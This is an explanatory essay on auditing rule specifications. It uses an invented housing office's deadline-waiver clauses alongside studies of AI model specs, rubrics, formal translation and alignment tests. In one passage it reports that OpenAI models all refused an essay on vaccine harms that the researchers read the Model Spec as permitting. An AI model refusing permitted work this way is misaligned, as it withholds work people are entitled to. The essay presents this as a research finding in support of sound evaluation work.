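The files may show which clause takes priority. Suppose the two hospital patients whom officers refused both had an authorised representative, and none of the other 61 did (also invented). The auditor can then record that clause 71 takes priority over clause 14, and attach the two files. Two files are weak evidence, so the officers should be able to reject this priority without rejecting the clauses.

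The Model Spec settles many of its conflicts by giving each section a level of authority, and the higher level takes priority. A housing office could similarly put legal duties above office policy, and office policy above habit. Levels don't help when two clauses have the same authority, as clauses 14 and 71 presumably do. The 120 clauses form 7,140 pairs, but most could never conflict. The office needs to rank one clause above the other only when both could apply to the same file and lead to different verdicts.

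### Naming the executor

The man's file shows that the same 120 clauses can give different verdicts depending on who applies them. Clifford and colleagues measured how often this happens with machine-written principles. They divide the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles based on people's choices. An annotator takes one principle and one pair of answers, and records which answer the principle favours or that the principle doesn't apply. An executor uses the principles to make a final choice.

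The experiments used three datasets of human choices between chatbot answers (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) and six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model, a program selected a list of 30 principles and gave the same list to several executors. One executor was an LLM judge, a language model that read the list and chose an answer. The others combined the annotator's votes by explicit rules. Majority vote counts the votes, priority vote follows the applicable principle with the best record, and a decision tree applies a chain of tests to the votes.

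Clifford and colleagues then refined the principles and repeated the test. Their procedure drops weak principles early. For middling ones, it shows a model cases where the principle succeeded and cases where it failed, and asks for a better version. These are the average results on held-out choices:

| Executor | Matches the human choice: original principles | Matches the human choice: refined principles | Agrees with the LLM judge: original principles | Agrees with the LLM judge: refined principles |
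|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the LLM judge and majority vote chose the same answer 73% of the time, which is not impressive given that two coin flips would agree half the time. Refinement raised agreement to 78%, although each figure is uncertain by about four points either way. The improvement is probably due to the exceptions that many refined principles include. One favours concrete details except when the user has asked for brevity. Such a principle states which consideration takes priority in a conflict, so the executor has less to decide.

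The readers also disagreed about individual principles. When two different models both thought a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time with the original principles and 73% with the refined ones. When one model annotated the original principles again, it agreed with itself about 81% of the time. Clifford and colleagues stress the gap between 72% and 81%, which suggests that models understand the words differently. But most of the disagreement appears even with a single model. An auditor who runs an executor only once could mistake that inconsistency for a fault in the text.

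These figures probably overstate the problem for the housing office. A principle from one of the original lists, "Select the response that emphasizes mood-setting elements", leaves far more to interpretation than a clause about hospital dates. Clauses about serious hardship may be closer to the chatbot principles in this respect.

An audit has to treat the specification's text and its executor, the model or person that applies it, as one object. An LLM judge can fill gaps in the clauses with assumptions about housing that aren't in the text, and those assumptions might account for much of a high agreement rate. If the office later switches models, the officers' endorsements of the wording still stand, but the agreement rate can't be assumed to hold for the new model. The audit record should therefore give the model's name, version, instructions and settings, and state what the executor does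 when no clause applies. If a clerk applies the clauses by hand, the record should describe the clerk's training.

An office can avoid a language model's hidden judgement by choosing an explicit rule, but some rules are too large to print. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree which reproduces majority vote over *d* principles, for odd *d*, needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints. With 31 principles, a branch can end in "waive" only after at least 16 votes for waiving. That leaves at most 15 votes unchecked, so one endpoint covers at most $2^{15}$ of the $2^{30}$ combinations that should lead to a waiver. The tree therefore needs at least $2^{15}$, or 32,768, endpoints. A fixed order of priority needs only 2*d* + 1, which is 241 for 120 clauses. Officers could follow a priority list on paper, although in these experiments priority vote matched people's choices slightly less often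 than counting did.

### Ordinary or formal language

A program can apply clause 14 without any judgement if someone writes it as a formula. Let *d* be the day the applicant left hospital and *a* the day of the application. For anyone who was in hospital on the closing date, the clause becomes

$$0 \le a-d \le 30 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{waive}.$$

The formula gives the same answer every time, and it exposes a gap in the English. For a woman who applied from her hospital bed, four days late, *a* − *d* is negative, so she gets no waiver. Without the "0 ≤", she would get one. The English clause doesn't clearly cover her, because she hadn't left hospital, though the officers would surely want to help her.

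Xie and colleagues argue that translating a specification into formal wording flattens the differences between "may", "should" and "must", and loses defaults and exceptions. An office could define hardship as a list of yes-or-no facts, but the definition would then leave out anything else officers notice.

Supporters of formal specifications often claim that people can read and check them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about time. None had tested it on people other than its authors. Siu and colleagues tested it with 62 adults, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. Each participant saw 30 specifications for a simple game of capture the flag and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.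 The specifications appeared as formulas, English text or decision trees.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who called every one valid would have averaged about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications. They did well on the valid ones but were wrong more often than right on those that allowed a loss. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither version made a significant difference.

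Participants did no better with the English version than with the formulas, although they preferred it. The symbols therefore can't have been the main difficulty, and the result doesn't show that the housing office should keep to English. Participants had to consider every plan that a specification allowed, and Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped once they had found a winning one. An officer would make the same mistake by approving clause 14 after thinking of one deserving patient.

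People seem to do better when they judge one case at a time. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people decided whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula, and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. The comparison is loose, because the earlier study offered two answers instead of three and its participants already knew the logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) takes the idea further with a method in which the user never writes or reads a formula. Users only mark examples of behaviour as acceptable or not, and answer questions in ordinary language when they can.

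A sensible compromise for the housing office is to keep the English text as the version that officers accept or reject, and to formalise only dates, amounts and the order of priority. Someone then has to check that each formula means the same as its clause.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues studied this kind of check in mathematics in *Beyond Compilation* (2026). They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, a formal language with a program that checks whether statements are well formed. The program cannot check whether a translation has the same meaning as the original. One system, built on GPT-5.2, produced well-formed translations for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also passed a test of meaning.

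To pass that test, a translation needed at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness from each of two language models from different developers. Zhang and colleagues checked the test against people who didn't know its results. On a random sample of another system's translations, its verdict matched the majority of three reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. People confirmed about 96% of its acceptances in two audits, but only 77% to 81% of its rejections. When a statement had two translations, the team also had a program try to prove that each implied the other. It succeeded for 113 of 183 pairs. A failure didn't show that the translations differed, since the proof might have been too hard to find.

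One of the faulty translations dealt with sets of matrices in which every matrix has an inverse. Lean's library assigns zero as the "inverse" of a matrix that has none, so the translation also covered a set containing only the zero matrix, for which the statement is false. Housing software could fail in a similar way if it stored a missing discharge date as 1 January 1900. Clause 14 would then deny the applicant a waiver without producing an error message.

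Letting a system revise its translation until the program accepts the result can produce more translations that are well-formed but have the wrong meaning. When Zhang and colleagues gave the GPT-5.2 system access to Lean's error messages, the share of well-formed translations rose by 49 percentage points on average, but about 22 of those points were translations that failed the test of meaning.

Newer models make far fewer errors, and this changes what a rejection means. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations of 94% and 96% of the statements without any tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these translations in total, but a review by two other AI systems found real errors in only four. (One of the reviewers was Opus 5.5 itself, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations.) Suppose that a share *e* of translations is wrong, and that the judge rejects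 a share *f* of the correct ones and accepts a share *m* of the wrong ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

If *f* and *m* are both 10%, the share of rejections that are real errors is 79% when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are wrong. Officers who must check a dozen false alarms for each real error may stop checking carefully.

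The housing office has an easier task than the mathematicians because clause 14 depends on only a few dates and yes-or-no facts. A program can run two independent translations on every realistic combination of these and list the combinations where the results differ. If only one translation had the "0 ≤", the list would include the case of the woman who applied from her hospital bed.

### Searching for contradictions

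Some faults come to light without any verdict from an officer. Two clauses contradict each other if some possible situation meets the conditions of both and nobody could do what both require. In the notation of Xie and colleagues, with the surrounding context left out, rules *i* and *j* are inconsistent if

$$\exists s:\; P_i(s)\wedge P_j(s)\wedge \mathrm{UNSAT}\big(Q_i(s),Q_j(s)\big),$$

where *s* is a situation, *P* a rule's conditions, *Q* the behaviour it requires, and UNSAT means that no behaviour satisfies both requirements. Clauses 14 and 71 meet this definition until the office states which one wins.

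Xie and colleagues grouped the 405 rules of the Model Spec by topic and authority into 32 units of 5 to 26 rules, because comparing every pair would have taken over 80,000 comparisons. They then had Claude Opus 5 examine each unit for contradictions five times. For every contradiction it reported, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing else in the text resolved the conflict. This produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

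In one confirmed case, a developer whose software will read the model's output wants only a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the model to follow such instructions without comment, while another requires it to point out false premises.

The proof requirement made a large difference. When the team gave the same model the same units but asked only for contradictions and a free-form explanation, it reported 221 contradictions, of which reviewers confirmed three. When the model received the whole document in one prompt, it reported 16, and reviewers confirmed none. Many of the false alarms occurred because the model overlooked an exception elsewhere in the text.

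Some of the five confirmed cases are more convincing than others. In one, a parent who has endangered a child asks for reassurance that she isn't a bad mother. One rule says the assistant *may* be polite to avoid worsening someone's worries about their self-image, and another forbids flattery. A model that politely withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule, so the pair doesn't seem to meet the team's own definition. The text may still need an edit, since readers could be unsure whether reassurance is allowed.

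The search also misses an unknown number of contradictions. The five passes produced only 17 reports of 13 distinct candidates, so at least nine candidates were reported only once, and further passes might well have found more. The method compares rules two at a time and only within one level of authority, so it could miss three rules that conflict only in combination. It would also miss cases where the order of authority itself gives a bad result.

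The housing office can run a simpler search first. An annotator marks which clauses apply to each of the 2,000 files, and a program lists every file on which two clauses lead to opposite verdicts. Each conflict on the list therefore involves a real applicant. But no file involves a failed online form, so a conflict between clause 57 and another clause would turn up only in an invented case.

### Finding vague wording through disagreement

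Clauses can be free of contradictions and still be too vague to apply. One way to find vague wording is to give several models the same text and see where their answers differ. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as a request for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. They scored answers from 12 models on a seven-point scale for how strongly each answer favoured either value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

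The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five broke it on 9.7% of the requests on which they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they largely agreed. If very different answers all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy. In some of these cases the researchers found conflicting principles, such as assuming good intentions and withholding risky information.

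Xie and colleagues object that divergence between models is only indirect evidence about the text. Models differ in training and ability, and outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec a given model was trained on. Two models could therefore disagree even when a rule is clear.

The objection has less force against another part of the same study. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete Model Spec and asked each to judge whether 5,000 answers complied. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. The researchers read some of the disagreements and traced most of them to different interpretations, not oversights. For example, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 found no false statements in it and judged that it complied. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that deliberately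 leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. An editor could settle this by stating whether an omission can count as an inaccuracy. All three models are now old, and newer ones might agree more often, though perhaps only because their training has given them similar habits.

In the housing office, the auditor could give the 120 clauses and 300 files to three models from different developers, and ask each for a verdict and the clause that decided it. Each model should judge every file twice, because the auditor can learn little about differences between models from a file on which a model contradicts itself. Suppose the models repeatedly disagree about invented files in which the online form failed. Clause 57 compares a failed form with a paper form that went missing in the post. One model might require proof that the applicant tried to submit the online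 form, as the office does for lost post, while the others don't. The officers would then have to decide whether to require proof, and the auditor would add their answer to the clause.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that a specification is right. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All the OpenAI models refused, although the researchers read the Model Spec as requiring them to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. A search for disagreement would have missed this request because the models all responded the same way.

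A text can also be clear, consistent and wrong. If the 30 days in clause 14 run from the wrong date, the other clauses may not contradict it. Every model would apply the clause the same way, and a formula could reproduce it exactly. The mistake would show only when an officer decided a case that depended on the date.

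## Testing the specification on cases people have decided

An auditor can find mistakes like the wrong date in clause 14 by having officers decide a set of cases, having the executor decide the same cases from the text, and investigating every disagreement. The officers need no special skill, since deciding cases is their job. But what the auditor can conclude depends heavily on how the cases were chosen and who applied the text.

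### Running the test

The test needs cases that the model never saw while writing the specification. A model can write a clause that fits only one odd case, and testing the clause on that same case would only confirm that the model copied it correctly. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model some of each participant's ratings of things such as opinions or possibly toxic messages, and had it describe that person's values in ordinary language. Another model then used the description to predict the person's remaining ratings.

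The predicting model did even better when it saw the earlier ratings themselves. On the four largest datasets, the descriptions gave over 70% of the improvement that the raw ratings did, measured by the probability the model assigned to the person's real answers. An office can run the same comparison. If the executor matches the officers much better with old decisions than with the 120 clauses, the clauses have left out something that the files contain.

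The housing office gave the model all 2,000 of its old decisions, so none are left for a test. The office can use later applications instead, some of which will involve the online form. Suppose it draws 300 files at random from the past year's 600 or so late applications. (These figures are invented, as are all the office's figures below.) The office should fix the wording of the specification before the draw, because if someone edits a clause after seeing a test file, that file is no longer a test of the clause.

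The officers give blind verdicts on the 300 files, under the conditions the office has set for settled verdicts, and explain each verdict in a sentence. At eight files a day each, the seven officers need five or six working days. The executor then gets exactly the same papers and returns a verdict and the clause that decided it. If an officer had a hospital letter that the executor lacked, a mismatch between their verdicts might be due to the letter rather than the clause.

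Suppose that the verdicts differ on 36 files, for an agreement rate of 88%. The officer goes through each of her mismatches with the auditor, and they decide what went wrong. For example, a woman applied 26 days after her treatment ended but 41 days after she left hospital. The officer waived the deadline, but the executor refused because it found no clause that covered the woman, so the text is at fault. In another file, the applicant had left hospital 29 days earlier, but the executor miscounted the days. In a third, the officer had overlooked a page. The final tally might be 12 faults in the text, 7 errors by the executor and 15 slips by officers, with 2 files on which the officer still can't decide.

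This step is weak because the officer now knows a machine disagreed with her, and she may call her own verdict a slip to avoid an argument. The auditor can check the number of slips against her self-agreement. If her self-agreement is 90%, about 15 of the 36 mismatches should be slips, so 27 would suggest that officers are deferring to the machine.

It also helps to return some files on which the officer and the executor agreed, and to have the officer decide every returned file again before she learns which ones those were. Otherwise the review can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody looks for files on which the officer and the specification made the same mistake. The auditor should read the clause the executor cited on some of these matching files, because the executor can reach the officer's verdict by accident, for example by waiving the deadline for a hospital patient under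 a clause about lost post.

When a specification disagrees with the verdict used as the standard, the verdict is sometimes wrong, so an auditor shouldn't blame the specification for every mismatch. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested grading rubrics for spreadsheet tasks by applying them to attempts from three AI models. On 20 tasks, these attempts led to the repair of a rubric that had passed a check against a single attempt. AI reviewers audited 19 of the repairs and found that the benchmark's reference solution was wrong on 11 of those tasks. This isn't an estimate of the benchmark's error rate, because disagreement had singled out these tasks.

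The reviewers judged that 11 of the 19 repairs improved the rubrics and 4 made them worse. Some repaired rubrics had begun to accept a mistake that all three models shared. A housing office would run the same risk if it rewrote a clause whenever several language models outvoted an officer.

Once the housing office has corrected the faulty clauses, it needs to test them on new files. Hasanbeig and colleagues checked their repaired rubrics on the same attempts that had prompted the repairs, so, as they acknowledge, their results don't show a gain on new material. The corrected clause 14 will of course handle the woman with the 41-day gap, but the office doesn't yet know whether it will handle patients whose treatment has no clear end.

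### How many cases

Suppose that a share *p* of all files would expose a fault in the specification. The chance that *n* random files expose none is $(1-p)^n$. The largest *p* that would still allow a clean result 5% of the time is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With *n* = 300, this gives 0.99%. An auditor who finds no fault in 300 random files can therefore say with 95% confidence that the specification is wrong on at most about 1% of files of this kind. Smaller samples support much weaker claims:

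| Random files with no fault | Highest fault rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A clean result here means no faults after the officers have explained the mismatches. A test will almost never produce zero mismatches, because officers make slips.

Most tests will turn up some faults, and the auditor will then want to estimate the rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is safe whatever the true rate is. If $\hat p$ is the share of mismatches in the sample, then

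$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

To be within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor sets *t* to 0.03 and the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 40}{2\times 0.03^2}\approx 2{,}050.$$

That is more than three years of late applications, and it would occupy all seven officers for over seven weeks. The usual bell-curve approximation is less cautious and requires about 1,070 files in the worst case, or about 450 if the mismatch rate is near 12%. The lower figure depends on guessing the rate the test is meant to measure, but an office with some earlier results can make a reasonable guess. By the same approximation, the 88% from 300 files has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.7 points.

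Halving the margin of error takes four times as many files. All these figures are valid only if the auditor drew the files at random from the kind of cases the specification will decide. If a factory closes next year and the office receives hundreds of applications from people who have just lost their jobs, last year's sample may be little help in predicting how well the specification will decide those applications.

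### Rare cases and deliberate search

A low average fault rate can hide a serious fault in a small group. Suppose that 1% of late applicants have fled violence at home, and that a wrong refusal could send them back to it. If the specification gets half of these cases wrong and everything else right, its overall fault rate is only 0.5%. An auditor who tests 300 random files has a $0.995^{300}$, or 22%, chance of missing the fault. Testing ten files from this group instead reduces that chance to $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%.

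Even after ten files without a fault, the specification could be wrong on as many as 26% of such cases, as the table shows. If the officers won't accept more than 5%, the auditor needs 59 files without a fault. Only about six of the 600 late applications each year will come from people who fled violence, so the office would have to borrow files from other councils or invent realistic ones.

Stratified sampling lets the auditor look closely at small groups and still estimate an overall rate. The auditor divides the files into groups before drawing any, takes a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its share of real applications:

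$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h.$$

Suppose the auditor tests 10 files from people who fled violence and 290 others, and finds 5 faults in the small group and 3 in the large one. The raw rate of 8 faults in 300 files, or 2.7%, overstates the overall rate because the grave cases in the small group make up 3.3% of the sample but only 1% of all files. The weighted rate is 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 1.03%, or about 1.5%. The auditor should also report the 50% fault rate in the small group separately, since it is the most important number in the test.

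The office may also want to group files by clause, because a random sample can miss rare ones. A clause that applies to one application in 200 has a 22% chance of not appearing in any of 300 random files, and a specification with 120 clauses may contain dozens like it. The auditor can set aside a few files for each clause, and one file will often test several.

Grouping works only if someone can recognise a grave case before anyone has decided it. A clerk could search the files for police reports and letters from refuges, but might miss an applicant who wrote only that she "had to leave".

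An auditor can also look for mismatches on purpose, for example in applications on either side of the 30-day limit, files on which two clauses conflict, and pairs of files that differ in a single detail. Hasanbeig and colleagues use an invented spreadsheet task to show how comparing two attempts can reveal a gap in a rubric. A user asks for a column of totals, and the rubric checks that the column exists and that the sums are correct. One attempt fills the column with formulas and another pastes in the finished numbers. Both pass, although only the formulas will update when the data change. Similarly, the auditor could give officers two applications that are identical except that one applicant has had a waiver before. If the officers decide the two differently, and no clause mentions earlier waivers, the specification is missing a clause.

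Files that an auditor picks because they look hard can't show how often a specification disagrees with human decisions overall. If an auditor tries 100 such files and finds 40 mismatches, the 40% partly reflects the auditor's skill at picking hard files. A less experienced auditor might have found only five. For the same reason, a search that finds no mismatches puts no upper limit on the number of faults. Weighting can correct for this only if the auditor set each file's chance of being picked beforehand, for example by drawing files near the 30-day limit three times as often as others. Random and hand-picked files should therefore be recorded separately, and only the random ones should count towards the agreement rate. Faults found in the hand-picked files still need fixing, however unusual the files are.

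### A driver's test for values

Checking hundreds of files takes a lot of work, and in some settings a few good questions can replace them. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design a "driver's test", a short set of questions that would prove whether any robot shares the tester's values. They count a robot as exactly aligned if it behaves as well as possible by the tester's standards from any starting situation.

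In one of their examples, a robot moves around a grid that represents an island. The tester gives it 50 points for reaching a green goal, takes away 1 point for each white square it visits and takes away 50 for entering blue water. More generally, the tester's reward for a situation *s* is a weighted sum of its features,

$$R(s)=w^{T}\phi(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ lists the features, such as the colour of the square, and *w* gives their weights. The robot has weights of its own, *w′*, which the tester can't see. Each question shows the robot two routes and asks which it prefers. If it prefers route B to route A, its weights must satisfy

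$$w'^{T}\big(\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)\big)>0,$$

where $\Phi$ adds up the features along a route and counts later steps slightly less. Each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a dividing line. On the island, two questions are enough. One checks that the robot would rather go to the goal than wander over more white squares, and the other that it would rather cross white squares than water. Any robot that gives the right answers will behave correctly everywhere on the island, provided that some assumptions hold.

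A tester who can only watch what a robot does can never be certain that it is aligned without assuming that the robot consistently maximises some reward, that this reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the tester uses the same features. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because a robot acting at random might happen to choose well every time. They also prove that two questions can be enough to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments, but the tester must be able to build special environments, and each "question" reveals everything the robot would do in one of them.

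Suppose an executor ranks a housing office's late applications by a score of *a* points for each level of need, minus *b* points for each day late. The auditor asks whether the executor would rank one applicant above another if her need were one level higher but she applied 12 days later. If yes, *a* is more than 12 times *b*. If the answer changes to no at 20 days, *a* is less than 20 times *b*. The auditor can use these two answers to work out how the executor would rank thousands of other pairs.

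The 120 clauses don't fit the proof's assumptions. Clauses 14 and 57 have no weights in common, so the auditor can't infer anything about failed online forms from correct answers about hospital patients. An exception can reverse the verdict for one narrow group and leave every other file unchanged. Officers and language models may also understand "hardship" differently, in which case they don't share the features that the proof requires. If the executor is a language model, it might not give the same answer twice.

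The officers' side of the comparison is no easier, because people usually can't write down their own weights. Brown and colleagues studied this problem in a driving simulation, generating the test from preferences between pairs of drives. When a program with known values supplied the preferences, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

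For a specification in ordinary language, the useful part of this work is its treatment of redundant questions. One method Brown and colleagues tried picks the situations where a wrong move would do the most harm, and many of the resulting questions tested the same thing. An auditor who picked ten patients who had all applied within a week of leaving hospital would have much the same problem. The office could also use a short test for any part of the specification that is a points formula, and random files for the rest.

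### Verdicts, checklists and comparisons

So far the officers have answered "waive" or "refuse". They could instead score each application against a checklist, or say which of two applications has the stronger case. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these last two methods in *JudgmentBench*, a study of 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for jurors.

The quality of a legal memo has no answer key, so the researchers built differences in quality into the documents. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write several versions for each task, with instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and completeness. Each lawyer scored three documents against an expert-written rubric on some tasks and compared the same kinds of document in pairs on others, but never used both methods on one task. The researchers then measured how well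 each method recovered the intended order.

| | Comparing two documents | Scoring against a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect order and 0 no relation. The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 is large partly because the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task before calculating the correlations. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels. If each is right two times in three, independently of the others, the majority will be right more than nine times in ten. A single lawyer's comparison is much less reliable than the high correlation suggests, and the second row is a better guide for an office that has one officer per file.

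Length may explain much of the advantage. The better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to make it the longer one, and lawyers judged 300 of these reversed pairs. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over guessing is associated with length. A longer memo may be better because it covers more exceptions, as they point out, but some lawyers may just have preferred the longer document.

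The rubrics may also have been a poor match for these differences in quality. On about three-quarters of the criteria, a better document and a worse one received the same number of points. A rubric that covered the six ways the documents differed might have done better. Still, comparison also worked better than the rubrics for all eight language models tested as judges, and it took people less than half the time.

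For the housing office, comparisons would be most useful where a clause depends on a matter of degree, such as how serious a hardship is. An officer may find it hard to say whether losing a job is "serious", but easy to say that it is worse than a broken boiler. The executor can rank the same pairs, and the auditor can count how often the officer and the executor agree. But an officer can rank two applications and still refuse both, so the office would also need some ordinary verdicts to show where waivers should begin.

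Yang and colleagues note that rubric scores, unlike a bare preference, can show why someone preferred a document. An officer could fill in a checklist after giving her verdict, which would help to explain a mismatch. The auditor shouldn't base the checklist on the 120 clauses, however, because the officer would then learn what the specification says and her later verdicts would no longer be blind.

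### Separating a bad text from a bad executor

When the executor gets a file wrong, the officer and the auditor can't always tell whether the clauses misled it or it misread them. One way to find out is to have people apply the text. Zhang and colleagues did this for RubricBench, their collection of paired chatbot answers. They drew 100 pairs at random and had two people with experience of evaluating language models choose the better answer in each, guided either by a rubric that experts had written or by one that the model Gemini had written. Gemini judged the pairs under the same two conditions. The figures show how often each choice matched the recorded human preference:

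| Who applied the rubric | Human-written rubric | Machine-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. Replacing the human-written rubrics with machine-written ones lowered people's scores by 31 points and Gemini's by 29. Replacing people with Gemini lowered scores by only 9 points with the human-written rubrics and 7 with the machine-written ones. Most of the fault must therefore lie in the machine-written rubrics, since even careful people did little better with them than Gemini, which scored 54%. Testing Gemini alone would not have ruled out the possibility that it had misread them.

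In one pair, for example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The machine-written one checks the arithmetic, so anyone who followed it faithfully would wrongly choose an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks.

These results don't show how good machine-written rubrics are in general. The 100 pairs were a random sample of RubricBench, which Zhang and colleagues had filled with hard pairs from existing datasets. They kept pairs with a complicated request, faulty reasoning behind the answers, or a worse answer that looked better, for example because it was at least one and a half times as long or more neatly formatted. Without any rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly only 38.8% of the time, which is worse than chance. A model that wrongly picks long and tidy answers may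 well write rubrics that reward them, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

The sample is also only 100 pairs, so the 61% has a margin of nearly 10 points either way. The 31-point gap between the rubrics is far too large to be chance, but the 9-point gap between people and Gemini could be mostly chance. The housing specification ought to be better than the machine-written rubrics, because it came from 2,000 decisions with reasons, while they came from the user's request alone.

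The housing office could use the same method, even if the numbers don't carry over. It could take the 36 mismatched files, mix in 24 on which the verdicts agreed, and give them to clerks who have never decided a waiver. For each file, two clerks would separately apply the clauses and write down which clause they used. They could also answer "the text doesn't say". If both refuse the woman who left hospital 41 days earlier, as the executor did, the text is at fault. If both reach the officer's verdict by a clause that the executor ignored, the executor is at fault. If the clerks disagree, the wording is probably too vague.

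The clerks should be new to waivers because an experienced officer would repair a bad clause without noticing. Even a new clerk might do this, for example by waiving the deadline for a woman who applied from her hospital bed, although clause 14 doesn't clearly cover her. Requiring clerks to name a clause makes such repairs easier to spot. Each clerk should also see each file only once. The people in the RubricBench test worked with both kinds of rubric, and anyone who judges the same case twice may remember the earlier answer.

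Sometimes the text is sound but the executor applies it wrongly. In another RubricBench case, the rubric required a screenplay about a real National Football League quarterback. One answer was a screenplay about an invented player. The other named a real player, but put him in college football and wasn't a screenplay. A model acting as judge marked both answers as failing a requirement, then counted the items each had met and chose the one with four out of five, treating a strict condition as one point among several. A housing executor could make the same mistake by letting three minor clauses outweigh a legal duty.

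In another case, both answers met every item in the rubric, and the model invented an extra criterion to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues also count this as an executor's failure, but it looks more like a fault in the rubric, which gave no way to break a tie. A person would have had to invent one too.

### Substituting someone else's specification

The agreement rate can be high, and the review of the mismatches clean, even if the specification's particular clauses contribute little. Many late applications are so easy that any sensible executor with any sensible rules would decide them correctly. An auditor can measure the clauses' contribution by running the same test with a specification of someone else's judgement and comparing the agreement rates.

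In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) used this control on descriptions of 14 historical figures who had written autobiographies. Software he had developed read half of each autobiography and wrote a document of about 5,000 words on how the person reasoned. A language model then used the document to predict how the person would react to situations from the other half. Five language models scored each prediction from 1 to 5 by comparing it with what the person had written.

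For the 13 people with complete results, Gulaya reports the average change in score compared with giving the model no document at all:

| Document given to the model | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| The right person's | +0.35 |
| A randomly chosen other person's | +0.15 |
| A person's from a distant culture and period | −0.25 |

The right document helped most, but a random stranger's document produced over 40% of the same gain. Gulaya attributes this to chance overlap between people. In one case, the wrong document led to nearly the same prediction as the right one by different reasoning, and scored 4.6 against the right one's 4.8. Another possible explanation is that having any document makes the model more likely to attempt an answer. Without one, the model often gave noncommittal answers, which score badly. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

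The negative result is also harder to interpret than it looks, because in about 61% of the responses based on a wrong document, the model pointed out that the document didn't fit the person named in the question. For example, when it received the document of Olaudah Equiano, who wrote against slavery in the 18th century, for a question about a German Egyptologist, it declined to predict. So part of the drop probably comes from refusals rather than wrong predictions. Language models did both the answering and the scoring, and no person gave a blind verdict. The study therefore shows how to build the control, but its numbers provide little evidence of how human judges would rate such documents.

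The housing office could borrow a specification from a neighbouring council that also waives deadlines for hardship. It should remove the council's name and anything else that shows the executor the document came from elsewhere. Suppose the office's own specification matches its officers' decisions on 264 of the 300 files, or 88%, and the neighbour's matches them on 249, or 83%. Most of the 88% agreement then reflects what the two councils have in common.

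The informative files are the ones on which the two specifications disagree. Suppose there are 45 of these, and the officers side with their own specification on 30 and the neighbour's on 15. If neither specification were better, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the office's specification captures something particular to its officers, and the auditor can read the 30 files to find out what.

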